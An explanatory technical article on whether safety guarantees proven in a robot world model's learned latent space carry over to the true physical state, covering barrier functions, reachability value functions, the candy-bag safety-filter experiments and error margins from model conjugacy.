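# Whether safety guarantees proven in a robot's learned latent space hold for its true state

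## World models, latent states and safety certificates

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change under each action the robot could take. The robot can plan by testing actions in the model before it moves. Researchers also use world models to compute, and in some cases prove, that the robot will avoid a failure. They do this inside the model because the real surroundings are too complicated to write down.

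*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) studies a Franka arm, a manipulator common in research labs, that lifts an open bag of Skittles in view of two cameras. A spill is easy to recognize once candy is on the table, but it is much harder to work out how the arm causes it, because the spill becomes unavoidable before it is visible. Once the arm has pulled the closed end of the bag up too fast, slowing down or turning the bag no longer helps. Nobody has good equations for a gripper, a soft bag and loose candy, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on 1,300 recorded trajectories and did their safety analysis on the latent states it computes from the camera images. They say the robot can offer an assurance only "in its representation of the world".

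Suppose someone correctly proves that those numbers will never enter the region that represents a spill. What does this imply about the real bag?

### From the bag to the latent state

The true state $x$ is everything physical that determines what happens next and whether it is safe: the arm's joint angles and speeds, the shape of the bag, and the position of each candy. It changes according to $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action. The robot never has access to $x$, only to an observation $y = g(x)$ from its sensors, here two camera images and joint readings. A learned function, the encoder $E$, turns the observation into a latent state $z = E(y)$. A second learned function, the latent dynamics $f_z$, predicts the next latent state, $\hat z_{t+1} = f_z(z_t, a_t)$. The encoder and latent dynamics make up the world model.

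Many encoders take in more than the current frame, because a single image shows where the bag is but not how fast it is moving. The encoder in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) takes two consecutive images, the difference between them and the robot's own joint measurements.

Latent states vary widely in size. Nakamura and colleagues used 544 numbers in their simulations, compared with 49,152 in one color image of 128 by 128 pixels. For the candy bag, the latent state had 98,304 numbers, a quarter of what the two camera frames contain. Size is a poor guide to whether a latent state contains the quantity that matters. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, treats the internal state as a statistic learned from past observations that is adequate for some questions but not others, and it distinguishes sufficiency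 for a task from sufficiency for safety. For example, an encoder could preserve everything an arm needs to carry a cup to a shelf but nothing about how full the cup is.

### Reconstructing images or predicting embeddings

The information in $z$ depends on how the model is trained. The Dreamer line, which began with PlaNet in 2019, learns mainly by reconstruction. A decoder reproduces the observation from the latent state, and training penalizes the difference. Dreamer then trains a policy, a function that picks actions directly, on trajectories generated inside the model. Reconstruction pushes the model to encode everything visible in $z$. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) lists texture, lighting and sensor noise among the things such a model has to reproduce even though they are irrelevant or harmful to control.

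Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) have no decoder. They are trained to predict the next observation's embedding, which is the encoder's output for it. If the encoder maps every observation to the same vector, prediction is perfect but the model is useless. This failure is called collapse. One remedy is to freeze an encoder already trained on large image or video collections. *DINO-WM* does this with the image encoder DINOv2, and Nakamura and colleagues used DINO-WM for the candy bag. Another remedy is a training penalty that keeps the latent states spread out. TD-MPC2 uses neither remedy. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes it as having no decoder and planning with a learned estimate of future reward.

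None of these objectives measures safety. A spilled candy changes only a few of the pixels that a reconstruction loss compares, and an embedding loss has no term for the spill.

### Planning by imagined rollouts

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) has the planning loop in its plainest form. The robot encodes the current camera image, and also a photograph of the goal, which gives a goal latent $z_g$. It draws a batch of candidate action sequences, each $H$ steps long. It runs every sequence through the latent dynamics, feeding each prediction back in as the next input; such a run is a rollout. It then scores each sequence by how close the final prediction comes to the goal, which amounts to searching for

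$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \|\hat z_{t+H} - z_g\|_1 .$$

The search usually uses the cross-entropy method, which keeps the best few action sequences, draws a new batch around them, and repeats. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence, takes a new image and starts over.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) ran this loop at the largest scale so far for a model of this kind, with 8 billion parameters and 15,022 hours of robot video from 12 platforms. On a Franka arm, it plans 5 steps ahead and samples 4,096 action sequences per round, with 15 rounds for the first plan and 10 for each later one. It therefore evaluates about 61,000 sequences before the arm first moves. The arm then executes two actions, each of at most 5 centimeters, before the planner runs again. Planning is much faster with embeddings than with generated video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026)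 reports about 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2's robot model, against about 4 minutes with generated pixels.

Given one goal photograph and no training on the particular task, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped the object in 67% of trials, held it up until the end in 50%, and put it in the right place in 27%. The smallest model, with 22 million parameters, succeeded in 30%, 2% and 17%. There were thirty trials per task, so each figure could easily be off by fifteen points. $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy that turns images and a text instruction directly into actions, did better on pick-and-place (53%) but never completed the lift. This comparison is loose because its instructions and training were different.

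Latent planning works on real arms, but unreliably, and a success rate counts only the trials that reached the goal, so it doesn't show what happened to the cup in the others. Zholus and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's prediction error as training compute grows, and on real-robot recordings the curve levels off near 0.2. Training on longer rollouts lowered that floor, so it isn't fixed, but anyone who wants a guarantee should still expect some error to remain. The error is also measured as a distance between embeddings, which can't be read directly as centimeters or as an amount of spilled candy.

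A planner that searches tens of thousands of futures is also likely to find some that look good only because the model is wrong about them. Taking a new image every two actions corrects many of these mistakes, because the robot sees where its arm really is, but it can't undo a spill once candy has fallen out of the bag.

### Safe sets and certificates

For the bag, we want a statement about all future steps. Control theory gets such statements from certificates, which are functions that let us draw a conclusion about the whole future by checking a condition one step ahead at every state in a region.

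A cup on a tray is enough to show how they work. Let the true state be a single number $x$, the tilt in degrees, and let the cup spill beyond 30 degrees either way. The safe set is then $|x| \le 30$. Suppose the cup is top-heavy, so that its tilt doubles at every step unless the arm corrects it, and the arm can correct by at most 10 degrees:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + a_t, \qquad |a_t| \le 10 .$$

A set is forward invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. The safe set is not forward invariant here, whatever the arm does, because from 25 degrees even the best available correction leads to $2 \cdot 25 - 10 = 40$. The smaller interval $|x| \le 10$ is forward invariant if the arm corrects hard enough, since $2 \cdot 10 - 10 = 10$.

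A barrier function $h$ turns this into something one can check. It is nonnegative only inside the safe set, and along the system's motion it satisfies

$$h(x_{t+1}) - h(x_t) \ge -\alpha\, h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1 .$$

In other words, $h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)$. The value may shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ per step, so if it starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative. For the cup, $h(x) = 10 - |x|$ works. At 8 degrees $h$ is 2, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the next value must be at least 1, so the arm has to bring the tilt to 9 degrees or less, which any correction of 7 to 10 degrees does. The more natural candidate, $30 - |x|$, measures the current distance to a spill but is not a certificate, because at 25 degrees it equals 5 and one step later it is $-10$ at best.

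A Lyapunov function $W$ certifies that a system settles at a target, which is a stronger property than staying within bounds. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and satisfies $W(x_{t+1}) \le \rho\, W(x_t)$ for some $\rho$ with $0 \le \rho < 1$. If the arm always applies $a = -1.5x$, which it has the strength to do for tilts up to about 6.7 degrees, the tilt halves at each step and $W(x) = x^2$ falls to a quarter of its previous value. Starting from 6 degrees, $W$ takes the values 36, 9, 2.25 and so on. Within that range every set of the form $W \le c$ is forward invariant, so a Lyapunov function can also prove safety.

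The reachability value function settles from which states the system can still avoid failure. It starts from a margin $\ell(x)$ that is negative exactly in the failure region, here $30 - |x|$, and solves

$$V(x) = \min\{\ell(x),\ \max_a V(f(x,a))\} .$$

$V(x)$ is the smallest margin the system will reach if it acts as well as it can from now on. At a tilt of 8 degrees, $V$ is 22, because the arm can straighten the cup and the margin never gets smaller than it is now. At 12 degrees, even with full correction at every step, the tilt grows to 14, 18, 26 and then 42, so $V$ is negative although the cup is still 18 degrees short of spilling. Likewise, once the candy bag has been yanked, failure is unavoidable even though it hasn't happened yet. A safety filter is a controller that checks $V$ or $h$ before each action and overrides the action if necessary.

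### Two paths to the next latent state

For the cup, $x$ and $f$ were known. For the bag they are not, so engineers compute the same functions on $z$ and $f_z$. As Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, point out, a guarantee about $f_z$ alone is of no immediate use, because the system that moves is $f$. The connection between the two runs along a pair of paths from the same true state:

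```
move, then encode:      x --f-->  next x  --E-->   encoded next latent state
encode, then predict:   x --E-->  z       --f_z--> predicted next latent state
```

(Here $E(x)$ is short for the encoder applied to whatever the sensors deliver in state $x$.) If the paths always ended at the same point, the latent dynamics would reproduce the encoded motion exactly. In practice there is a gap, and the model error $\gamma$ bounds it over a region $\mathcal D$ of true states:

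$$\sup_{x \in \mathcal D} \| E(f(x,a)) - f_z(E(x),a) \| \le \gamma ,$$

with $a$ the action that the controller takes in state $x$. Lutkus and colleagues also define the comparison the other way round, mapping the prediction back and measuring the gap among true states. The forward version needs no decoder, which suits JEPA models.

A small error in the learned dynamics can make a latent safety guarantee fail for the true state. Suppose the encoder reports the cup's tilt in tens of degrees, $z = x/10$, and the learned dynamics are $f_z(z,a) = 1.9z + a/10$. The true coefficient is 2, so the model is 5% off. In this model, $h(z) = 1.1 - |z|$ is a valid barrier function. At the edge, $z = 1.1$, full correction leads to $1.9 \cdot 1.1 - 1 = 1.09$, which is back inside, so the proof covers every tilt up to 11 degrees. But if a real cup starts at 11 degrees, its tilt goes to 12, 14, 18, 26 and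 42 even with full correction, and it spills at the fifth step. After the first step, the predicted and true latent states differ by only 0.11, or about one degree. A new camera image at that point would show the cup outside the certified region, but the spill was already unavoidable at 11 degrees.

### Where the proof and the robot can part

A safety guarantee proven in latent space can fail to hold for the robot's true state for three reasons: the model makes prediction errors, the encoder discards information, or the robot encounters situations unlike the training data.

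A safety proof in latent space can fail to protect the true state even when the latent model makes no prediction errors, because the encoder may discard information that safety depends on. Suppose that a full cup spills at a tilt of 5 degrees and a half-full one at 30, that the liquid does not affect how the cup tips, and that the encoder keeps the tilt but discards the liquid level. Two cups at the same tilt then have the same latent state. An accurate latent model predicts the tilt of both exactly, and a proof that the tilt stays under 10 degrees is correct for both, but the full cup can still spill. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system of this kind, in which the latent model is exact and the latent signals always indicate safety while the physical state becomes unsafe without limit.

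Standard training does not prevent an encoder from dropping information that matters for safety. Toso and colleagues prove that, for some linear systems, an encoder can minimize a loss combining prediction error and an anti-collapse penalty while dropping every unstable mode, that is, every direction in which a small deviation grows by itself. The cup's tilt is such a direction. A controller can then steer the latent state to zero while the true state diverges. This existence result does not show how often trained encoders behave this way, but it does mean that a low training loss is no evidence that the encoder kept what matters. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) distinguishes between information the encoder drops and information the observation never contained. A second encoder can recover the first kind but not the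 second, such as the position of candy that the bag hides from both cameras.

The bound $\gamma$ applies only within a region, so it may not hold in unfamiliar situations. *V-JEPA 2* limited each sampled action to about 13 centimeters of arm movement because larger ones were rare in the training data. This keeps the actions familiar, but the kitchen or the contents of the bag may still be new. Statistical error bounds have the same limit. Conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from errors on held-out cases, assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. Checking the certificate does not show whether a situation is unfamiliar, because the barrier inequality may hold even at vectors $z$ that no camera image would ever produce.

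## Building a safety filter in the latent space

For the cup, the value function $V$ came from two known formulas, one for the motion and one for the distance to a spill. Nakamura and colleagues replaced both formulas with networks trained on recordings of the candy bag and used a third network to approximate $V$.

### From recordings to a filter

The 1,300 recordings consist of 1,000 of random arm motions, 150 in which a person picks up the bag without spilling, and 150 in which candy spills onto the table. The spills are deliberate because a filter can only protect against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data has to include some. Nakamura and colleagues trained only the latent dynamics, which predict the next embedding from the last three frames and actions.

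Next, someone has to label the failures. The lead author did this for all 1,300 recordings in about 2.5 hours, marking the one frame in each that separates the safe part from the spill. Frames between the yank that makes a spill unavoidable and the visible spill are therefore labeled safe, and the value function has to identify them as states where it is too late to prevent failure.

A small network, the failure classifier $\ell_\mu$, then learns to give safe latent states a positive score and failed ones a negative score. It minimizes

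$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe } z}\max\{0,\ \delta-\ell_\mu(z)\}\;+\;\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed } z}\max\{0,\ \delta+\ell_\mu(z)\},$$

where $\delta$ is a positive constant. The loss reaches zero once every safe frame scores at least $\delta$ and every failed frame at most $-\delta$. The classifier takes the place of the cup's margin $30-|x|$, but it is not a distance. A bag lying flat on the table and a bag a tenth of a second from spilling can both score $\delta$.

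With a margin and a model of the motion in hand, the safety Bellman equation has the same form as before:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell_\mu(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $\hat z'$ is the latent state that the dynamics predict after action $a$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, which some world models need because they predict a spread of next states. Averaging can hide a danger. If an action leads to a value of 0.5 nine times in ten and to $-1$ otherwise, the average is 0.35, and the action passes although it fails one time in ten. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the worst of several samples could replace the average. The model for the bag predicts a single next state, so the problem doesn't arise there.

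Nobody can solve this equation exactly over hundreds of dimensions, so they approximate the solution by reinforcement learning, which improves a guess for $V$ by repeatedly applying the right-hand side. As *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, the plain equation is unsuitable for this because the update is not a contraction: it need not bring two different guesses closer together. The usual remedy is a discount factor $\beta$ slightly below 1 (0.9999 here), which blends in the current margin:

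$$V(z)=(1-\beta)\,\ell_\mu(z)+\beta\min\Big\{\ell_\mu(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}.$$

This version has exactly one solution, which approaches the original $V$ as $\beta$ approaches 1. When $\beta$ is below 1, however, the solution can have the wrong sign. For example, a cup tilted at 10.5 degrees will spill even with full correction. Its tilt goes to 11, 12, 14, 18, 26 and then 42 degrees, so the true value is $-12$. With $\beta=0.9$ and each rollout ending at the spill, the discounted values from 42 degrees back to 11 are $-12$, $-10.4$, $-8.2$, $-5.7$, $-3.4$ and $-1.1$, and the value at 10.5 degrees is $+0.9$. A filter using these values would accept the 10.5-degree state even though a spill is certain. With $\beta=0.9999$, the sign flips only if the spill is thousands of steps away, so the practical error is small.

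El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, eliminate the error for continuous-time systems. They shrink future margins toward zero, which leaves every sign unchanged, and prove that the resulting equation also has a unique solution.

A critic network $Q(z,a)$ estimates the value of taking action $a$ in latent state $z$, and an actor network learns to choose the action with the highest estimated value. After training, the actor serves as the backup policy. Both networks learn entirely from rollouts inside the world model, so this stage causes no more real spills. Each rollout starts from a recorded observation, because a random latent vector might not correspond to any image in the training data. In the vehicle test below, each rollout ends after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the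 data.

At run time the filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed action and checks its value:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a^{\text{task}} & \text{if } V\big(f_z(z_t,a^{\text{task}})\big)>\epsilon,\\ \pi_b(z_t) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a^{\text{task}}$ is the proposed action and $\pi_b$ the backup policy. With an exact value function the sign alone would decide, and $\epsilon$ could be zero. Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 for the bag. They first squeeze the classifier's scores into the range from $-1$ to 1, so 0.3 is a sizable buffer, but it does not correspond to any number of centimeters or candies.

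### A vehicle with a known answer

Nakamura and colleagues tested the learned filter on a problem small enough to solve exactly, so they could see how close it came to the right answer. A simulated car drives at 1 meter per second and can go straight or turn at 1.25 radians per second in either direction. It has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 meters. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 meters, so if it points straight at the obstacle's center, it can no longer miss once it is about half a meter from the edge. The latent filter had to learn this from overhead images and the car's heading in 2,000 recordings of random driving. The baseline used the same reinforcement learning but received the true position, dynamics and margin.

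The latent filter and the baseline had nearly equal $F_1$ scores, at 0.984 and 0.987. This score combines missed dangers with false alarms, and a perfect filter scores 1. The latent filter's errors are better for a safety filter, though, because fewer of them were missed dangers. It wrongly passed 0.3% of all states and wrongly flagged 2.1%, while the baseline wrongly passed 1.1% and wrongly flagged 0.8%. About 22% of the states were truly unsafe, so the latent filter missed roughly one unsafe state in seventy and the baseline one in twenty.

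Once the filter recognizes danger, its backup policy must steer the robot away. From 250 starting states where the exact controller stays safe, the latent backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240, and the baseline's policy did so from 246. The baseline used neither images nor a world model, so its four crashes show that reinforcement learning alone leaves some error even when everything else is exact.

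In a further test, the training data contained no right turns, and the filter flagged states as unsafe when only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. The filter erred towards caution only because the missing data showed a way to avoid the obstacle. It would be too permissive if the data lacked examples of a way to fail.

### Blocks and candy

The next test used a simulated arm to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but must not topple them, so a collision detector would not help. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the end of the sequence, at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while the value function flagged step 14, when they began to tip.

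Over 50 runs, the unfiltered policy toppled a block in 36% and the filtered policy in 20%, lifting the green block in all the others. Nakamura and colleagues also tried SQRL, a method that learns the probability of a future failure and overrides any action above a chosen risk. With a risk limit of 0.1, SQRL toppled a block in 28% of runs. A limit of 0.05 reduced this to 22% but left the task unfinished in 70%. With 50 runs, it is hard to tell whether the latent filter is safer than the stricter SQRL, but it clearly lets the arm finish the task more often.

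For the real bag, the researchers trained a deliberately bad policy. A person demonstrated 100 lifts by the closed end of the bag, with the opening sealed on the inside so that nothing could fall out. The policy learned to copy these lifts and was then tested with the bag open. Without the filter, it spilled in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the candy. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, losing a single Skittle in three of those runs and 24% of the candy in the fourth. The filter did not impair a good policy trained on lifts from the middle of the bag, which lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

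The improvement is probably not due to chance, but fifteen runs are too few to estimate the remaining risk precisely. Four spills in 15 runs are compatible with a true spill rate from about 8% to 55%. The count also includes only runs that began with a successful grasp.

Finally, they replayed a lift known to cause a spill, changing something each time. The filter still prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer and more papery, though with one of them it began to intervene before the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the latent dynamics model was at fault, since the encoder produces similar embeddings for all the bags. If so, the similar embeddings contributed to the failure, because they led the model to predict that the new bag would move like the old one.

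### Smoother corrections

When the original filter intervenes, the backup policy takes over the whole arm. It has learned only to avoid spills, so it often just keeps the bag on the table. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, correct the proposed action instead. Their filter, LatentCBF, samples thousands of actions and picks the one closest to the proposal that satisfies

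$$Q(z,a)-\epsilon\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\big(V(z)-\epsilon\big).$$

This is the barrier inequality from the cup, with learned values in place of $h$.

The existing critic did this poorly for two reasons. First, the classifier's scores jump at the edge of the failure region and are nearly flat elsewhere, so the critic scores most actions about equally until just before failure. LatentCBF adds a training penalty that keeps the classifier's slope near a chosen value between safe and failed examples. Second, the critic was trained mainly on the backup policy's cautious actions but now had to score the task policy's actions, so LatentCBF takes half of the training rollouts from the task policy.

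A theorem supports the first change. If $L_\ell$, $L_V$ and $L_f$ are the most that the margin, the value and the next state can change per unit of change in the state, then

$$L_V\le L_\ell\,\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta L_f}\Big\}\qquad\text{if } \beta L_f<1 .$$

A gentle margin therefore gives a gentle value function, but the condition is demanding. With $\beta=0.9999$, it requires $L_f$ to be below about 1.0001, meaning that nearby states hardly move apart. The cup, which doubles every deviation, is far outside it. The stronger evidence for the smoother margin is the test on the real arm, with 60 trials per filter:

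| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the backup policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Correcting the action, no slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only LatentCBF also got more bags off the table. Zero spills in 60 trials is still consistent with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues evaluate 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds by using only the critic, whereas predicting the outcomes with the world model exhausted the graphics card's memory at 50 actions. But a filter that skips the prediction has no forecast to compare with the next image.

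### Other encoders and other constraints

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to compare safety filters built on five pretrained image encoders and on encoders trained from scratch. Its main result is that the encoder should keep learning while the filter trains. Continued training lowered the number of violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. For one version of DINOv2 in a vehicle task, the average fell from 4.96 failed states per episode to 0.60.

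Adding a learned filter can make a robot less safe. In the same vehicle task, the unfiltered controller averaged 8.18 failed states per episode, and four of the six filters with frozen encoders did worse. Encoders that separated failed from safe images well did not reliably produce the best filters. Training the encoder instead of freezing it changes the latent space, so the latent dynamics trained on the old space no longer apply and must be retrained.

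Each of these filters uses one fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define failure with an image, for example of objects swept into a part of the table that should stay clear. The margin is then the negative of the similarity between the current latent state and the encoded failure image. A small network first maps both to features relevant to failure, because raw embeddings gave a poor measure of similarity. During training, any recorded image can serve as the failure image. In the vehicle test, this filter performed about as well as one trained on a single fixed obstacle. Its $F_1$ was 0.971, against 0.980 for the fixed filter, and its backup policy stayed safe from 92.4% of the starting states, against 90.8%.

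*AnySafe* also uses conformal calibration to set the threshold at which two images count as showing the same failure, based on pairs that a person has judged to match. In the vehicle test, the threshold should recognize at least 99.5% of such pairs, but the backup policy still hit the obstacle from 7.6% of the starts that were truly safe. The 99.5% figure applies only to the similarity measure, not to the value function or the backup policy learned from it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the same threshold can be applied to an exact value function, and they assume that the learned one has small errors.

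More recently, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, state the constraint in words and find that the filter partly transfers to constraints absent from its training. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses a latent filter for obstacle avoidance on a real Unitree G1 humanoid.

### What the word "guarantee" covers

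These methods rest on a short proof. By the undiscounted Bellman equation, $V(z)$ is never larger than the current margin or the best value available at the next step. So if $V(z)\ge 0$, the system is not in failure now, and some action leads to a state whose value is at least as high. The same holds at that state and at every later one, so the system can avoid failure forever. The set where $V\ge 0$ is also the largest set from which this is possible.

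The argument needs an exact $V$ for a known margin and known, deterministic dynamics. For the discounted equation, exact updates at every state provably converge to a single solution. Reinforcement learning makes approximate updates at sampled states, so this proof does not cover the network it produces. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation "currently lacks formal assurances".

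An override also needs a proof. Mootz and colleagues show that refusing an action keeps a recoverable system recoverable if the backup policy can bring it to a failure-free region and hold it there. Nobody has identified such a region for the candy bag. Calculation also can't help if the sensors don't detect the danger. For example, the camera-only filter in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) keeps a robot on a hot plate because its images don't show heat.

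The proof therefore depends on five learned parts, each of which needs its own check:

| Learned part | What the proof needs from it | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | States with the same latent state are equally safe | A check of what the encoder discards |
| Latent dynamics | Predictions match the encoded true motion | A measured error bound and a margin that absorbs it, with a monitor for unfamiliar situations |
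| Failure classifier | Every failed state gets a negative score | Calibration on held-out failures, then tests against real outcomes |
| Value function | It solves the Bellman equation exactly | Planning with calibrated error bounds, for which the learned filter serves as a baseline |
| Backup policy | It keeps the system safe whenever that is possible | Tests from states where the filter intervenes |

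Checking each part separately is not enough, because an error in one part can cause errors in another. The critic learns from the classifier's scores at latent states predicted by the dynamics model. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the candy stays in the bag, the classifier correctly scores the predicted state as safe, and the critic learns to rate a dangerous lift as safe. The classifier and critic would both pass a test on their own inputs, so the error to bound in this case is the one in the dynamics model.

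## Turning model error into a safety margin

Suppose an engineer has tested the candy-bag model and is confident that its one-step prediction error never exceeds some number $\gamma$. The filter should then keep further from danger than it would with a perfect model. Lutkus and colleagues worked out the extra margin, which depends on $\gamma$, on how steeply the certificate changes across the latent space, and on how fast the certificate is allowed to fall from one step to the next.

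### Forward and backward error

Two systems are conjugate if a change of coordinates turns the motion of one exactly into the motion of the other. A learned latent model only comes close to this, and Lutkus and colleagues define two conjugacy errors that measure how close. In both, the controller chooses its action from the latent state, so $a=\pi(E(x))$. The forward error is the $\gamma$ defined earlier, which bounds the gap between the encoded true next state and the predicted one. The backward error compares true states instead. It needs a function $E^{-1}$ that picks, for each latent state, one true state that encodes to it:

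$$\sup_{x\in\mathcal D}\big\|f(x,a)-E^{-1}\big(f_z(E(x),a)\big)\big\|\le\gamma .$$

A backward error has physical units, which makes it easier to interpret, but it is harder to keep small. The cup's encoder keeps the tilt and drops the liquid level, so $E^{-1}$ has to fill in some level, say half full. For a full cup, the decoded prediction is then off by half a cup, even when the predicted tilt is perfect and the forward error is zero. The theorem below accepts either error, and Lutkus and colleagues used both as training losses. In continuous time, velocities replace next states and $\gamma$ becomes an error per second.

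### How much one step can cost

Let $h$ be a barrier function for the latent model with rate $\alpha$, and let $L$ be its Lipschitz constant, the most that $h$ can change per unit of distance in the latent space. The true next latent state lies within $\gamma$ of the predicted one, so the barrier's value there is lower by at most $L\gamma$:

$$h(E(x_{t+1}))\ \ge\ h\big(f_z(E(x_t),a_t)\big)-L\gamma\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(E(x_t))-L\gamma .$$

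The second inequality is the barrier condition from the cup on the tray. With an imperfect model the value can dip below zero, but only to the level where recovery and loss balance. If $h(E(x_t))$ is exactly $-L\gamma/\alpha$, the barrier condition raises it by $\alpha\cdot L\gamma/\alpha=L\gamma$, and the model error can take away no more than that. The set

$$\{x:\ h(E(x))\ge -L\gamma/\alpha\}$$

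is therefore forward invariant for the true system.

In the cup example, the true tilt doubles at each step, while the model multiplies it by 1.9, so at a latent state $z$ (the tilt in tens of degrees) the error is $0.1|z|$. For tilts up to 9 degrees, the error is at most $\gamma=0.09$. Take the barrier $h(z)=0.8-|z|$, which has $L=1$, and set $\alpha=1$. The barrier condition then requires the predicted next tilt to be at most 8 degrees. This can be met even from 9 degrees, where full correction gives a predicted tilt of 7.1 degrees. The floor on $h$ is $-0.09$, so the true tilt never exceeds 8.9 degrees.

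The same calculation rejects the barrier $1.1-|z|$, which was valid for the model but still ended in a spill. Its error bound is at least 0.11, so the barrier condition would have to hold on an enlarged set that reaches 12.1 degrees or more. It fails at 12.1 degrees, where the model predicts that even full correction leads to 13 degrees, further from safety. A barrier whose condition only just holds at its edge, as this one's does, leaves no margin for model error.

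A larger $\alpha$ lets the system approach the boundary faster where $h$ is positive, but where $h$ is negative it requires $h$ to recover a larger fraction of its depth below zero at every step. A large $\alpha$ therefore gives a thin margin only if the robot's actions are strong enough to achieve that recovery.

The safety margin depends on the product of $L$ and the error $\gamma$, so $\gamma$ alone means little. If an engineer rescales all latent states by ten, $\gamma$ grows tenfold, $L$ shrinks tenfold, and the margin stays the same. A steeper certificate has a larger $L$, so it needs a larger margin for the same error. If a certificate inherits the jump in the candy-bag classifier's scores, even a small prediction error there can require a margin as large as the barrier's whole range. LatentCBF's slope penalty therefore also helps keep the margin small.

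### Why the margin does not grow with time

Anyone who has watched a long rollout drift away from reality might expect the margin to widen with every step. Applying the one-step inequality repeatedly shows why it does not:

$$h(E(x_t))\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)^t\,h(E(x_0))-L\gamma\big[1+(1-\alpha)+\dots+(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\big].$$

The sum in brackets never exceeds $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, an error contributes $L\gamma$ when it occurs, half of that one step later and a quarter two steps later, so all past errors together contribute less than $2L\gamma$.

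This works because every step starts from $E(x_t)$, the encoding of the robot's true state. In a rollout, by contrast, the cup model multiplies every earlier error by 1.9 at each step, so after ten steps the total can reach about 680 times the one-step bound. A controller that encodes a new observation before each action avoids this accumulation. If the arm executes two actions between images, as RoboJEPA's did, one step in the theorem covers both actions, and $\gamma$ has to bound the error after both.

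The theorem also assumes that $E$ is a function of the true state and that the robot can evaluate it exactly. Lutkus and colleagues leave control from images to future work. An encoder that reads several frames, for example, depends on past states as well as the present one, so $x$ would have to include those frames. *From Points to Sets* (2026) addresses a related case, where the robot knows only that its state lies in some set. It starts from the same invariance theorem and judges safety by the worst case over the encoding of the whole set, because a certificate evaluated at one estimated point can wrongly indicate safety.

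### An older result about disturbances

The margin has the same form as one that Kolathaya and Ames (2018) derived for disturbances in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. They showed that under a disturbance the controller did not plan for, a slightly larger set remains invariant, with the enlargement given by the disturbance's effect divided by the barrier's rate. For a latent model, the prediction error takes the place of the disturbance.

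An example from Kolathaya and Ames shows why the error bound must hold on the whole enlarged set. The system is $\dot x=-x+x^2u$, and safety means $x\le 2$. With $u=0$ the state shrinks toward zero, so applying no control is safe. Now let a disturbance add 1 to $u$. At $x=2$ the state moves outward at a speed of $-2+4=2$, and because the effect of the disturbance grows with $x^2$, the state grows without bound and no finite margin can contain it. Kolathaya and Ames changed the controller to $u=-x^2$, which pushes back harder the further out the state is. With this controller, a disturbance of at most 1 can carry the state no further than 2.25.

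For a learned model, the corresponding danger is measuring $\gamma$ near the center of the safe set, where most of the data lie. The enlarged set extends into states with less data, where the model may be less accurate.

### The enlarged set must exclude every unsafe state

So far the argument keeps $h(E(x))$ above a floor. It has yet to mention spills. Lutkus and colleagues connect the two through the latent safe set, which they construct by elimination: take all latent states and remove each one that some unsafe true state encodes to. In symbols, with $\mathcal S_x$ the safe set of true states and a superscript $c$ for the complement,

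$$\mathcal S_z=\big(E(\mathcal S_x^c)\big)^c .$$

The guarantee requires that

$$\{z:\ h(z)\ge -L\gamma/\alpha\}\subseteq \mathcal S_z .$$

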